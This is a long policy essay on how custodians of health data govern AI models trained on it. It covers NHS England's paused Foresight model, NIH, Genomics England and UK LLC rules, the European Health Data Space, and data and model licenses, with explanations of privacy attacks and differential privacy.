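medConfidential is the only source for several claims about 2026. It reports that a new legal direction now allows uses of the pandemic GP data beyond Covid-19, that HDR UK has applied to move its work to a smaller environment in Wales, and that nobody has submitted Foresight for fresh approval. The first claim is plausible because NHS England was already opening another GP data platform, OpenSAFELY, to other kinds of research in 2025, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

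### One approval and thousands of possible questions

A data access committee normally approves a research question. One of the eight proposals was to study how patients with an irregular heartbeat used health care before and after the pandemic. The study would produce tables and a paper, which a reviewer can compare with the application.

Foresight doesn't fit this arrangement because its task, predicting the next event in a record, isn't specific to Covid-19. According to Ellershaw, it can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary of 40,000 codes, at any point in time. A researcher can switch from studying heart attacks after a Covid-19 infection to studying depression in teenagers by looking for a different code in the simulated futures, without changing the model's weights.

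The researchers have a reasonable argument that Foresight was a Covid-19 project. They planned to evaluate predictions for about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after an infection and over the whole of 2023, as direct and indirect effects of the pandemic. The agreement covered the impact of Covid-19 on health conditions, and the pandemic disrupted so much care that almost any later illness could count as an indirect effect. On this reading, however, the agreement's purpose excludes very little.

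There is also evidence on the other side. The first aim on Ellershaw's slides was to show that the NHS could train AI models on national data at scale. The poster lists demand forecasting and simulated clinical trials among the applications, and NHS England's case study includes a plan to go beyond Covid-19 research. None of this proves a breach, since a team can plan to ask for wider permission later. The model and its predictions also remain under the same agreement as the data, according to Ellershaw's slides.

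I think the disagreement comes down to when purpose limitation applies.

The restriction to Covid-19 research could govern only how people use a model, in which case the team could train a general predictor as long as they asked it only Covid-19 questions. If the restriction also governs training, building a general ability from Covid-19 data is already a new purpose, even if nobody ever uses that ability. Hawthorne's objection to training an AI program points toward this stricter reading, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would make the stricter rule law.

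Data minimization, the rule that researchers should receive only the data they need, doesn't guarantee that a model will be limited to Covid-19. The Advisory Group for Data asked for it in all eight proposals. But earlier diabetes, heart disease and asthma all plausibly affect how a person fares with Covid-19, so a team could justify keeping most of a patient's history and would end up with a general model.

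### Approving capabilities instead of questions

A committee could instead approve a list of events the model may be able to predict. Medical event models suit this approach because they can only output events in their vocabulary. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Mankowski, Ramsis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model trained on American records held by the software company Epic. With recorded deaths added to the data, the model could predict mortality among adults in hospices, hospitals and outpatient care. Its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A custodian could have blocked those predictions, at least in their direct form, by withholding the death records.

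The model uses the same medical codes as inputs and as predictions. If a committee removed diagnoses of depression, the model would lose information that might help it predict other illnesses. It could still predict prescriptions for antidepressants, which reveal much the same thing. A committee could instead leave the codes in and have software block certain outputs, but anyone with the model's weights could remove the block.

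Committees also can't know in advance how well a model will perform. Mankowski and colleagues say their model still needs testing across patient subgroups, common and rare events, and new settings. Approving capabilities would therefore take at least two decisions, one before training and another after tests on the finished model. The Advisory Group for Data was not yet making such decisions in June 2025, when it had to ask whether any of the eight projects would use AI.

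### Keeping the model inside and approving each use

NHS England already had half of this arrangement. The model was in the TRE, so NHS England could stop all work on it at once when GPs objected. Even medConfidential wrote that there was "no urgency," because it understood the model to be in a locked folder under NHS England's control. UK Biobank could not immediately stop all work on the copies it had sent out.

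Foresight lacked independent approval of each use. Reviewing every query would be slow, since a committee may take weeks to review a query that might run in seconds. Approving whole classes of use would be quicker, but it would recreate the umbrella unless people outside the programme made the decisions and could check a log of researchers' queries. The Advisory Group for Data came close to recommending something like this when it advised that data controllers should know how people use a model's outputs after a project ends.

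Confinement also leaves the custodian free to permit new uses later, because it limits who can use the model's abilities without removing them. If the 2026 direction is as medConfidential describes it, the government has widened the permitted uses of data that GPs supplied under a narrower promise. A general model trained under the old rules could be put to the new uses without retraining.

Clinical use would be even harder to accommodate. A doctor needs a forecast for an individual patient, but the checks on research results leaving the environment are much better suited to tables about groups. Other environments have written more detailed rules for keeping models inside, but NHS England's experience already shows that deciding where a model is kept and approving its uses are separate problems.

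### Releasing only findings

medConfidential favors a stricter rule. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it proposes that researchers build and test models inside the TRE and take out only new knowledge. Its example is RECOVERY, the British trial that found that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain Covid-19 patients. A result like that fits in a sentence, and other scientists can challenge it. A reviewer can also see whether it answers the approved question, which is impossible with a file of 243 million numbers.

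This would hold a general predictor to its purpose better than the other two approaches, but it gives up much of the reason for building one. Foresight is supposed to combine thousands of details from one person's history, and no short list of findings can reproduce that. medConfidential suggests researchers could use principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few, to understand what is going on. That may help describe patterns in the data, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the model gave a particular patient a high risk. A more useful compromise might be to release a formula for a single approved outcome, with few enough terms for a reviewer to read.

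Findings from a locked model are also hard for outside researchers to check, especially without the training data. The Advisory Group for Data warned that the training data for the consortium's models would not be readily available after the programme ended, which would make the work difficult to repeat.

The pause has not stopped others from building models of this type. Delphi-2M was trained on data from UK Biobank volunteers, and Curiosity, at 4.3 billion parameters, is nearly 18 times the size of Foresight. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes coded health records as general-purpose data for predicting patients' future health. But the pause has withheld a model trained on almost the whole population of England, including the patients with rare diseases whom smaller datasets tend to miss. How much better such a model would be for them is unknown, because the team's results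 never left the TRE.

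## NIH, Genomics England and UK LLC: rules that keep trained models inside

Foresight stayed in NHS England's environment under one agreement, but three other custodians apply similar restrictions as a general rule. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, bars researchers from passing on generative models they trained on its controlled genomic data. Genomics England and the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) let no trained model leave their research environments. UK LLC is a TRE that combines data from long-running studies of British volunteers with their health and other official records.

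All three are mainly guarding against models that leak records. But their rules also affect which models people build and who can use them.

### How NIH grants access

NIH expects scientists who produce large amounts of human genomic data with its funding to deposit the data in a repository, and one of the main repositories is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes how the data are usually shared. The depositing institution certifies that the data are appropriate to share. A researcher elsewhere then files a data access request, which an NIH data access committee approves or refuses. The NIH reviewers are federal employees, whereas Genomics England uses an independent committee.

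The committee's main job is to check that the proposed research fits what participants agreed to, so repositories sort participants into consent groups. The "general research use" group allows almost any research, another group allows health research but not studies of ancestry, and a disease-specific group might allow only work on diabetes. Some groups add conditions, such as no commercial use. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), which covers a draft policy, the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) urges researchers to seek general consent whenever possible and to justify anything narrower.

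The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, has turned such categories into machine-readable codes called the Data Use Ontology. Software can match a dataset coded for diabetes research with a diabetes project and flag a schizophrenia project for refusal. The codes mostly record which uses are allowed, although ASHG describes them as a way to classify how sensitive data is.

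The codes are limited as a way to shape models because they mainly describe the research topic. A team that counts genetic variants and a team that trains a large generative model can both truthfully code their work as diabetes research. One condition comes closer to covering model training, because it addresses whether researchers may use the data to develop methods such as software and algorithms. A custodian could add a similar code for training generative models. GA4GH wants consent forms to explicitly address AI training and the sharing of trained models.

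Researchers also complain about the access process. GA4GH asked NIH for predictable review times and fewer duplicate agreements. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) warned in its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026) that slow, complex or costly access puts early-career researchers and poorer institutions at a disadvantage, and criticized fragmented implementation across NIH's institutes. Neither organization gives figures for how long approval takes or how often committees disagree, so their comments are better evidence of dissatisfaction than of delay. But NIH seems to accept that practice varied. NIH (2025) ordered its repositories to adopt standard access processes from November 2025, noting that the number of repositories had grown substantially over a decade.

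The order contains no process for appealing a refusal, though it leaves the detailed procedures to a guidebook. The lack of an appeal would matter even more if committees started judging what models can do, because experts would disagree much more often about whether a model might be dangerous than about whether a project concerns diabetes. A refused applicant would then have a better case for a second opinion.

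### The March 2025 notice

In its March 2025 notice, NIH classed generative models and their parameters as "data derivatives," which its data use agreement already restricted. Researchers may therefore share such a model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they must destroy it when the project closes. UK Biobank, by contrast, lets researchers keep their models and share those that pass the researchers' own assessment.

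Researchers may still train generative models if NIH has approved that use. An earlier passage in the notice treats training as a possible disclosure that violates the agreement, but the later permission is more specific and presumably takes priority. A team can also delay destroying its model by renewing the project.

The notice names only generative models, not ordinary classifiers or polygenic scores. Polygenic scores, which geneticists routinely publish, add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of disease. Because NIH restricted a type of model that it considers likely to leak training data, a harmless generative model faces tighter limits than a troubling polygenic score.

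NIH also relies more on trust than the British custodians do. Approved researchers can often work with the data on their own institution's systems, where there is no airlock between a trained model and the outside world. NIH holds those institutions to a federal security standard, but security against intruders doesn't stop a team member from copying a model's weights. NIH's December draft policy (NIH, 2025) acknowledges a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that NIH proactively monitor whether researchers follow its rules on managing and securing genomic data. ASHG wants NIH to publish the penalties for misuse, which could include losing access to data and future funding.

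### A temporary pause, still in place

Two months after the notice, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) called the ban a temporary pause and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. It asked the public how serious the risk of leaks was, which privacy technologies might reduce it, and what else might help, but not whether some models might be dangerous even if they leaked nothing.

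The December draft lists types of human data that need controlled access, including genomes, protein measurements, health records and scans of the head. Repositories must review requests in advance, verify who is asking, restrict sharing with "countries of concern" and meet security standards. The draft didn't provide the guidance and has no rule on trained AI models.

NIH does have a rule for something similar, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel built from other people's genomes. Users upload partial data and get back the completed version, but never receive the panel. On the server NIH gives as an example, the software encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days. NIH asked whether approved researchers should also be able to run such servers, if they protect the panels from attack and a federal agency funds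 or operates the servers. A custodian could offer a trained model as a query service in the same way. GA4GH asked NIH to decide whether panels and models derived from controlled data may leave at all.

Other responses to NIH also raised AI. ASHG said that AI laboratories increasingly want genomic data for training, and asked for rules on when AI systems may "access, process, or learn from" it. GA4GH asked when researchers may train models on controlled data and when they may share them. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, was concerned about whether the repositories could hold all the data the draft would send them.

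In March, Boja (2026) restated the ban for the National Cancer Institute in *Data Sharing in Digital Age* and marked a slide about generative models "pre-decisional." At the end of August, NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed no guidance on sharing trained models. The list isn't exhaustive, but the pause appears to remain in force in December 2026, 20 months after it began.

NIH is still interested in training models. In October 2026 it announced that it was working with the US Department of Energy and the research organization Biohub on data for models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment.

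### Genomics England and UK LLC

Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train models inside, bring in a trained model after a review, and take out test statistics and other outputs that meet the airlock's rules. They can't take out a trained model. Genomics England also refuses projects that aim to train a model and export it, so a company that wants a product to sell has little reason to apply. This refusal probably affects which models people build there more than any check on a finished model could.

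UK LLC is stricter. In December 2025 it still let researchers bring in models for approved projects, but by 21 May 2026 it had banned pretrained and partly trained models, weights and related training materials from entering "under any circumstances." It cites public concern about data security, disclosure and unfair or biased results, and expects to allow more as it comes to understand the risks.

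The import ban affects what a model can learn much more directly than the export ban does. At Genomics England, a team could bring in a model already trained on general biology and test it on patients' genomes. A team at UK LLC has to train its model from scratch, as Foresight's developers did, using only the records in the environment. UK LLC covers far fewer people than Foresight's dataset, so its models will probably be narrower and weaker.

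UK LLC also deals with the problem that led NHS England to pause Foresight. In its December 2025 policy, UK LLC warned that generative models can predict a vast range of medical outcomes, including many that a project has no approval to study. It required development, training and analysis to stay within the project's approved scope, and its data team regularly audited projects and outputs. This follows the stricter reading of purpose limitation, under which the limits apply to training a model as well as using it.

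The May 2026 version no longer describes the audits, but applicants must still explain how they will keep AI work within scope. A team that wants to add AI to an approved project needs ethical approval for "novel or contentious research methods," and UK LLC says this would ultimately mean a new application.

UK LLC comes closest of the three custodians to reviewing what a model learns. Its reviewers check whether the work fits the team's approved research question. They could stop a team with permission to study asthma from training a general predictor of illness, but they have no stated test for whether the team's asthma model is biased.

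### What a trained model can give away

A model memorizes a record when its weights retain details it could have learned only from that record, such as one patient's exact sequence of diagnoses. People with unusual records are generally at greater risk because the model has few similar cases to learn from and may fit their individual records instead.

In its request for information, NIH cites a study of language models by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data, word for word. A genomic model might leak much less or much more, since DNA isn't text and the datasets are far smaller. The experiment does show that a developer's efforts to make a model behave well in normal use don't guarantee that they will prevent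 its training data from being extracted.

Membership inference is a subtler threat, because the attacker already has the person's record and learns only whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so an unusually accurate prediction suggests that the record was in the training data. This can be harmful if everyone in the training data has the same condition. If a model was trained only on people with HIV, an attacker who learns that a neighbor's record was in the dataset also learns the neighbor's diagnosis.

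Geneticists faced this problem before they had large AI models. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person had contributed to a pooled sample. The same method worked on published averages from genetic studies, so NIH moved those averages behind controlled access. NIH consulted on changing the rule in late 2017, according to its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, and reopened most of the averages the following year. That restriction lasted about a decade, so the current pause could last a long time too.

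An attack can look useless on average and still expose some people. Suppose an attack flags 1 percent of the people in the training data and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, it flags ten members and one outsider. Its overall accuracy is only about 50.5 percent, barely above chance, but ten of the eleven people it flags are members. If the attacker instead searches a million outsiders for the same 1,000 members, the attack flags about 1,000 outsiders along with the ten members, so nearly everyone it flags is an outsider. The danger therefore depends on what the attacker already knows, which a custodian can't control.

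Differential privacy limits such attacks mathematically. Let X and X′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(X) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with X and X′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can change the odds of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. In practice, the training program usually caps how far any one record can move the weights, then adds random noise to each adjustment.

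An attack therefore can't correctly flag members at a rate higher than e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and an ε of 1, no attack can catch more than about 0.27 percent of members. With an ε of 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000 and the limit is above 100 percent, so the limit no longer protects anyone at that false alarm rate. A developer can truthfully call a model trained with either ε differentially private, so a custodian needs to ask for the value.

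Differential privacy also changes what a model learns, because the noise obscures patterns that appear in only a few people. That is a serious loss for a model meant to recognize a rare genetic disease. The protection is also incomplete for genomes. ASHG points out that a person's DNA reveals information about relatives, and the guarantee for one person's record doesn't remove what a model learned from a sibling's.

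### How a checker can test a model

Two British projects have worked out how a TRE could decide whether to release a model. GRAIMATTER produced recommendations in 2022 on the technical, legal and practical questions. A later project, SACRO, developed software to help staff check research outputs. SACRO-ML, the package mentioned earlier, helps them check models.

A good check starts before training. The researcher tells the TRE that the team hopes to release a model, and staff set aside some records that won't be used to train it. Once the model is finished, the checker looks at its type. A "nearest neighbors" model classifies new patients by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so its file contains the training records and releasing the model would release the data.

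The checker then examines how the researchers configured the model. A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. If one group contains a single patient, the tree can reveal the patient's outcome to anyone who knows their answers. SACRO-ML provides versions of some common models that warn researchers about risky settings, such as those that allow very small groups.

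The checker then simulates attacks on the model. In one, the checker gives an attacking program the model's predictions for the training records and for the records set aside, and measures how well the program can tell the two groups apart. This test deliberately favors the attacker, since a real one would rarely have a list of who was in the training data. Another test hides one fact about each person, such as a diagnosis, and measures whether the model makes that fact easier to guess. A person then weighs the results and decides whether the model can leave.

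Even if a strong attack fails, the model may still leak, because someone may invent a better attack after the weights are public. Some of the strongest attacks also take a lot of computing power, because the tester has to train many comparison models with and without particular records. Foresight took four days to train on eight graphics processors, so training 64 comparison models of the same size would occupy those processors for 256 days. Small models are far more practical to test, and a custodian that lacks the resources to test a large one properly has a fair reason to keep it inside.

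These attacks test only for leaks, so passing them can't show that a model's abilities are safe.

### Less spread, but the same learning

The export bans therefore control where a model can be moved, but place almost no limit on what it learns. A model trained under Genomics England's rules has the same capabilities and dispositions inside the environment as it would have had without the ban, but it can do neither harm nor good outside. That could be a benefit if the model is dangerous, and some researchers have proposed export bans for biosecurity reasons.

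Genomics England and UK LLC are both reviewing their policies. If either lifts its export ban, researchers could export models already inside, along with whatever those models learned, after checks that would probably look only for leaks. NIH's rule goes further by requiring researchers to destroy the model when the project ends, but it is the hardest of the three to enforce, since a researcher who kept a copy of the weights might never get caught.

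The rules also hold back useful models. A medical model that has worked only on the population it learned from is a poor candidate for treating anyone else. Delphi-2M's developers could show that it worked beyond Britain because they tested the same weights on Danish records. A team that trained a model at Genomics England couldn't take it elsewhere for such a test, although outsiders can bring in their own models to test on Genomics England's genomes. UK LLC doesn't let models in or out for testing. In its earlier policy, UK LLC acknowledged that researchers may want to validate models on outside data or use them in clinics, but it made no exception for either purpose.

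NIH's rule makes validation easier, because another approved team can receive the model and test it. The requirement to destroy models is harder to defend scientifically, because anyone who later doubts a published result can apply for the same data and train a new model but can't inspect the original. AMIA asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development and to clarify whether secure environments and federated analysis, which sends the computation to wherever the data is held, would meet its requirements. Federated training wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because each site sends back changes to the weights that can also leak records. A literal reading of Genomics England's ban might therefore block them.

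A query service like NIH's imputation servers looks more promising for clinical use. A hospital could send in a patient's data and get a prediction back, while the custodian kept the weights, logged each request and refused uses it hadn't approved. The custodian would need to limit the number of queries, because attackers can use them to test whether a person's data was in the training set. It would also have to run a reliable medical service, which is a very different job from hosting research.

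## The European Health Data Space and data licenses: naming forbidden uses

NIH, Genomics England and UK LLC restrict where a trained model may go, regardless of its purpose. A custodian can instead allow the model to be released but forbid certain uses. European Union law lists forbidden uses, as do some data and model licenses. These lists can shape models only if they still apply to a model trained on the data and someone notices when a user breaks them.

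*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space. It governs "secondary use" of health data, which mostly means research, policy and other uses beyond treating the patient. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genomes, clinical trials and research cohorts apply two years later. Nobody holds a permit under the regulation yet, so for now we can judge it only by its text.

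### Who decides

The regulation requires hospitals, biobanks, drug companies and makers of wellness apps to offer their data for secondary use. Each member state must set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications in place of the custodian. The access body must approve an application if it meets the legal criteria and the security risks are under control, so a biobank could not refuse just because it disliked the model a company planned to build. If it deliberately withheld the data, the access body could fine it for each day of delay. Member states may add stricter safeguards for data from genomes, biobanks and a few other sources, but custodians in the EU will generally have less discretion than UK Biobank or Genomics England.

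A successful applicant receives a data permit, which specifies the data, the purpose, who may work with the data and any special conditions. The permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The permit holder works in a secure processing environment, the regulation's name for a TRE. The access body reviews downloads to make sure they contain only non-personal data. The data in the TRE must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, but there is no matching rule for models trained on it.

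Access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them, and publish each decision with reasons within 30 working days. This could have helped in the Foresight dispute by giving GPs a chance to see the model's stated purpose before training began. Refused applicants can also complain, an option that NIH's order on access does not include.

### Allowed and forbidden purposes

Article 53 lists six allowed purposes. Only public bodies and those acting for them may use the data for public health work, policymaking and official statistics. Anyone may apply to use it for the other three, which are teaching, scientific research and improving care. Research includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms."

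Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*, give non-binding advice on how to apply the list. They point out that training an AI system is not a research purpose in itself, so the project also needs a scientific aim and method. A company can show these with a study protocol, ethics approval or peer-reviewed funding, and a commercial motive doesn't disqualify the project. A project is harder to classify when the company mostly wants to train an existing system and would learn little that is new. Access bodies are supposed to judge whether such a project counts as science, but Andacheh and colleagues admit it is unclear how access bodies can do this without also judging the project's quality.

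Article 54 forbids five kinds of use:

- decisions that harm people, based on their health data
- discrimination in jobs, insurance, credit and other services
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products, such as weapons, tobacco or anything designed to be addictive
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law

Access bodies must also consider risks to defense and public security. This duty and the ban on developing weapons give them some grounds to refuse a project because of what its model could do.

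The list mostly sorts projects by purpose, though. Andacheh and colleagues would refuse an online gambling operator that wants records of addiction and mental illness to model how its users behave, but they would allow a company to use similar modeling to develop a regulated treatment for gambling addiction. Both models might learn to recognize people who struggle to stop gambling, and a casino could find the treatment model just as useful as the one that was refused. Approving the treatment project therefore works only if the company keeps control of its model.

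The regulation puts far fewer restrictions on data that doesn't concern identifiable people. Holders must make such data available to everyone through open databases, and the preamble singles out pathogen genomes as especially valuable. These genomes pose little risk to patients' privacy, but a model trained on them could learn about dangerous viruses.

### A permit for a model that ends up with an insurer

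Suppose a software company wants the records of two million patients to train a model that predicts which illnesses a person will develop over the next ten years. The company says it will sell the model to hospitals.

Under Article 67, the company describes the intended use, the expected benefit and its safeguards against misuse, and names the staff who will see the data. It chooses scientific research as its purpose under Article 53. The access body then checks the application against the criteria in Article 68. Andacheh and colleagues list warning signs that should prompt more questions, including risk scores with consequences for individuals and automated profiling for health insurance. If the company already has an insurer in mind and hides this, it breaks the law as soon as it submits the application, because Article 54 bans *seeking* data for a forbidden use.

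Suppose the company is honest and gets its permit. It trains the model in a TRE that meets the requirements of Article 73, which include logging everything users do there. Article 61 forbids the company from sharing the health records with anyone the permit doesn't name.

Next, the company asks to take out the weights. Article 73 allows this only if they contain no personal data, which may be difficult to show. According to TechRepublic, data protection lawyer Kathryn Wynn thinks guidance from EU privacy regulators would make it hard for AI companies to claim anonymity. Extracting weights that contain personal data is a serious infringement under Article 64. If the weights contain none, the company can take the model out, and the regulation requires no separate review of what the model can do. TMF's *EHDS* (2026), slides from a German medical research network, similarly divides the rules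 into a phase for processing data and a later phase for reporting results. In the later phase, Article 61 requires the company to publish its results within 18 months.

Two years later, the company sells a copy of the model to a life insurer. The insurer enters each applicant's medical history and charges more if the model predicts serious illness. Article 54 forbids using data from a permit to set worse insurance terms. But the insurer uses histories it got from its own customers, and it never applied for a permit. The software company can argue that it stopped processing patients' records before it planned to sell to insurers.

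The access body could reply that training the model was a use of the records and that the higher premiums resulted from it. The preamble supports this reading, since it calls for a ban on "any attempt" to use health data to raise premiums, but a preamble can only guide a court's interpretation and does not itself prohibit anything. Andacheh and colleagues also treat the later use of research data for marketing as a breach, even if the original access was lawful, but their example involves reusing the data. Because Article 54 refers to processing data obtained through a permit, the company seems to have the better argument on the wording.

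An access body could avoid some of this uncertainty by adding a ban on insurance use to the permit's special conditions. The company would then have agreed to a limit on the model itself, though the insurer still wouldn't have agreed to anything. Such conditions would also suit general models like Foresight.

### Learning of the later use

The maximum fine for a forbidden use is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For processing data outside the terms of a permit, the maximum is half that. An access body can also revoke the permit and exclude the company from the system for up to five years. Revoking the permit achieves little once training is over, but exclusion could hurt a company that needs new records to keep its model accurate.

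None of this happens unless the access body learns of the sale. It can demand information from the company under Article 63, presumably including a list of customers, but it needs a reason to ask. The TRE's logs don't cover what happens to the weights after export. Applicants to the insurer are unlikely to help, because they see only a price. Article 100 gives them a right to compensation for damage from an infringement, but to claim it they would have to find out which model set the price and which data trained it.

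Andacheh and colleagues say that access bodies can usually identify only significant or systematic violations, and that by the time the press or the public raises an alarm, the harm has been done. They mention studies, presented as research into the causes of cancer, whose authors turned out to have links to the tobacco industry, and "post-COVID" projects with no real connection to Covid-19. The regulation also doesn't specify how long access bodies should monitor a user.

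Suppose the software company has a turnover of €100 million, so its maximum fine is €20 million. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most €1 million, and a €3 million contract with the insurer would still be profitable. With a 50 percent chance, the expected fine rises to as much as €10 million. Regulators could therefore deter more misuse by improving how they trace models than by raising the maximum fine.

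### MIMIC: terms written for records

MIMIC is a widely used collection of de-identified records from patients at a Boston hospital. Consent forms limit what researchers may do with much of NIH's data, but the hospital's ethics board waived the need for patients' consent, so MIMIC has no such forms and most of the limits on its use come from a contract.

MIT, which helped create MIMIC, requires users to take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. They can then download the records and work outside any TRE. The license on PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, is between the user and an MIT laboratory. It makes the data available for research and education, and forbids attempts to identify patients. The data use agreement also forbids sharing access.

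PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that sending records to an outside company's model can count as sharing access. Outside services must not retain the data, and PhysioNet strongly recommends that researchers run language models on their own machines. This should have much the same effect as UK Biobank's ban on public chatbots.

The license sets rules for records but not for trained models. PhysioNet's guidelines for building on MIMIC fill part of this gap. Under them, researchers should treat derived models as sensitive and share them only on PhysioNet under the same agreement. That would extend the terms to the next user and to later models built from the first. Practice has been looser, however. For example, anyone can download ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on MIMIC's clinical notes and released in 2019, without signing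 PhysioNet's agreement.

Other custodians have applied the terms of data licenses more firmly to model weights. To download one model on Hugging Face, users must accept the license for EHRSHOT, a collection of Stanford health records, and prove that they have taken a research ethics course. They must also promise not to use the model in experiments that harm people.

If a researcher broke the MIMIC license, the MIT laboratory would be the obvious party to bring a lawsuit. Patients didn't sign the license, so they would probably need to rely on privacy law. There doesn't appear to be any public court case over the terms, and cutting off a researcher's access is a much more practical penalty.

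### RAIL: terms that start with the model

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) contain behavioral clauses, which forbid particular uses. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under such licenses in 2022. The uses these licenses forbid include exploiting children, discriminating against protected groups and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. They also forbid using the models to give medical advice or interpret medical results. This medical clause might block a poorly built chatbot, but it would also block a carefully built tool that helps doctors.

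These licenses cover the original model, modified versions of it, and new models trained to imitate it using synthetic data it generated. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. These terms are much broader than anything in the MIMIC license.

The terms of Stable Diffusion's standard license extend to models derived from it, but the license explicitly excludes the data used to train it. A data custodian who wanted terms to carry over from a dataset to the models trained on it would need a license that treats those models as derivatives of the data. The Allen Institute for AI tried a related approach in 2023 with Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. Dolma's license banned uses such as military surveillance and required people to pass on the restrictions with anything they derived from the data. The institute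 switched to a permissive license in 2024. Developers had plenty of other web text, so strict terms would probably have driven users away from Dolma without changing many models.

The licensor can sue someone who breaks a RAIL license, and a company that passes on a model can enforce the terms against its own recipients. No court appears to have enforced a behavioral clause in a public ruling. Licensors would also struggle to notice most violations, because users can run the weights on their own computers.

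### The Kaitiakitanga License: keeping control with a community

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has collected recordings of the Māori language and used them to build speech tools. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori word for guardianship, it remains the guardian of its tools and of the recordings people contribute.

The terms vary between products. The license for Kaituhi, a transcription tool, forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The license for its programming interface, which lets other software use the speech tools, forbids surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech. A company that transcribed thousands of hours of radio with Kaituhi and trained a chatbot on the transcripts would break the license even if the chatbot never repeated a line of them.

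The license's limits are meant to control who builds Māori language models and who benefits from them, and have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Te Hiku Media argues that colonization held back Māori people's ability to develop and innovate, and that opening up their data and tools without restrictions would let others colonize them digitally.

The license also limits its custodian, Te Hiku Media, which may train its own pronunciation and speech recognition models on recordings from its app Rongo but promises to use them only for purposes that fit Māori values and help revive the language. A contributor might be able to hold it to that promise. For other breaches, Te Hiku Media is the natural plaintiff. No public court case appears to have tested the license, which Te Hiku Media describes as a work in progress. That flexibility suits a community whose views may change, but a court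 might find it hard to enforce terms that depend on shared values and that one side can rewrite.

A license on Te Hiku Media's tools couldn't stop OpenAI from using other sources. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on data it collected from the web, including more than 1,000 hours labeled as Māori.

### Is a model a copy of its data?

A company that trained a model on licensed data may argue that the license no longer matters because the model is neither a copy of the data nor a derivative work. The weights reflect patterns across many records, and copyright doesn't protect facts such as a patient's blood pressure. In November 2025 the High Court in London accepted part of this argument in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, ruling that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model didn't store them.

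A court in Munich reached a different result the same month in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, finding that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. Both were first-instance rulings on copyright, and they conflict less than they appear to because the courts made different findings about what the models had retained. Together they suggest that a medical model that learns general patterns and reproduces no records would usually not count as a copy of its training data. Passing the airlock checks described earlier would then help a developer argue that its model is not a copy.

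The custodian's best reply is that a signed contract can forbid things that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a license that banned commercial use of a phone directory on disc, even though the court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice likewise held that EU database law doesn't stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. A data use agreement can therefore ban selling a trained model to insurers, whether or not the model is a copy of anything. NIH relied on contract in this way when it defined generative models as data derivatives.

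This reply is strong but has two limits. First, the contract has to mention models or use words broad enough to include them. A license that only forbids sharing "the data" is still open to the argument about copies. Second, some US courts have refused to enforce contracts that they thought merely duplicated copyright. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court rejected a lyrics website's contract claim on those grounds. A ban on using a medical model for insurance resembles copyright less than a ban on copying text does, so it should be safer, but courts may disagree about where to draw the line.

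Winning in court might not achieve much either. A custodian that gives data to researchers for free will find it hard to prove a financial loss. A court order to stop distributing the model would probably be more useful, but only if the weights aren't already public.

### People who never signed

A contract binds the people who agree to it. If a researcher signs a license that forbids insurance use, trains a model and posts the weights online, the custodian can sue the researcher, but an insurer that downloads the weights has made no promise to the custodian. The court in *ProCD* similarly noted that the license inside the box would not affect someone who found the disc in the street.

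A custodian can try to bind later users by requiring each recipient to accept the same terms, as RAIL licenses and the EHRSHOT download page do. This works until someone posts a copy of the weights without the terms. Later users can then get the weights without agreeing to anything, and suing the person who posted them doesn't recover the copies.

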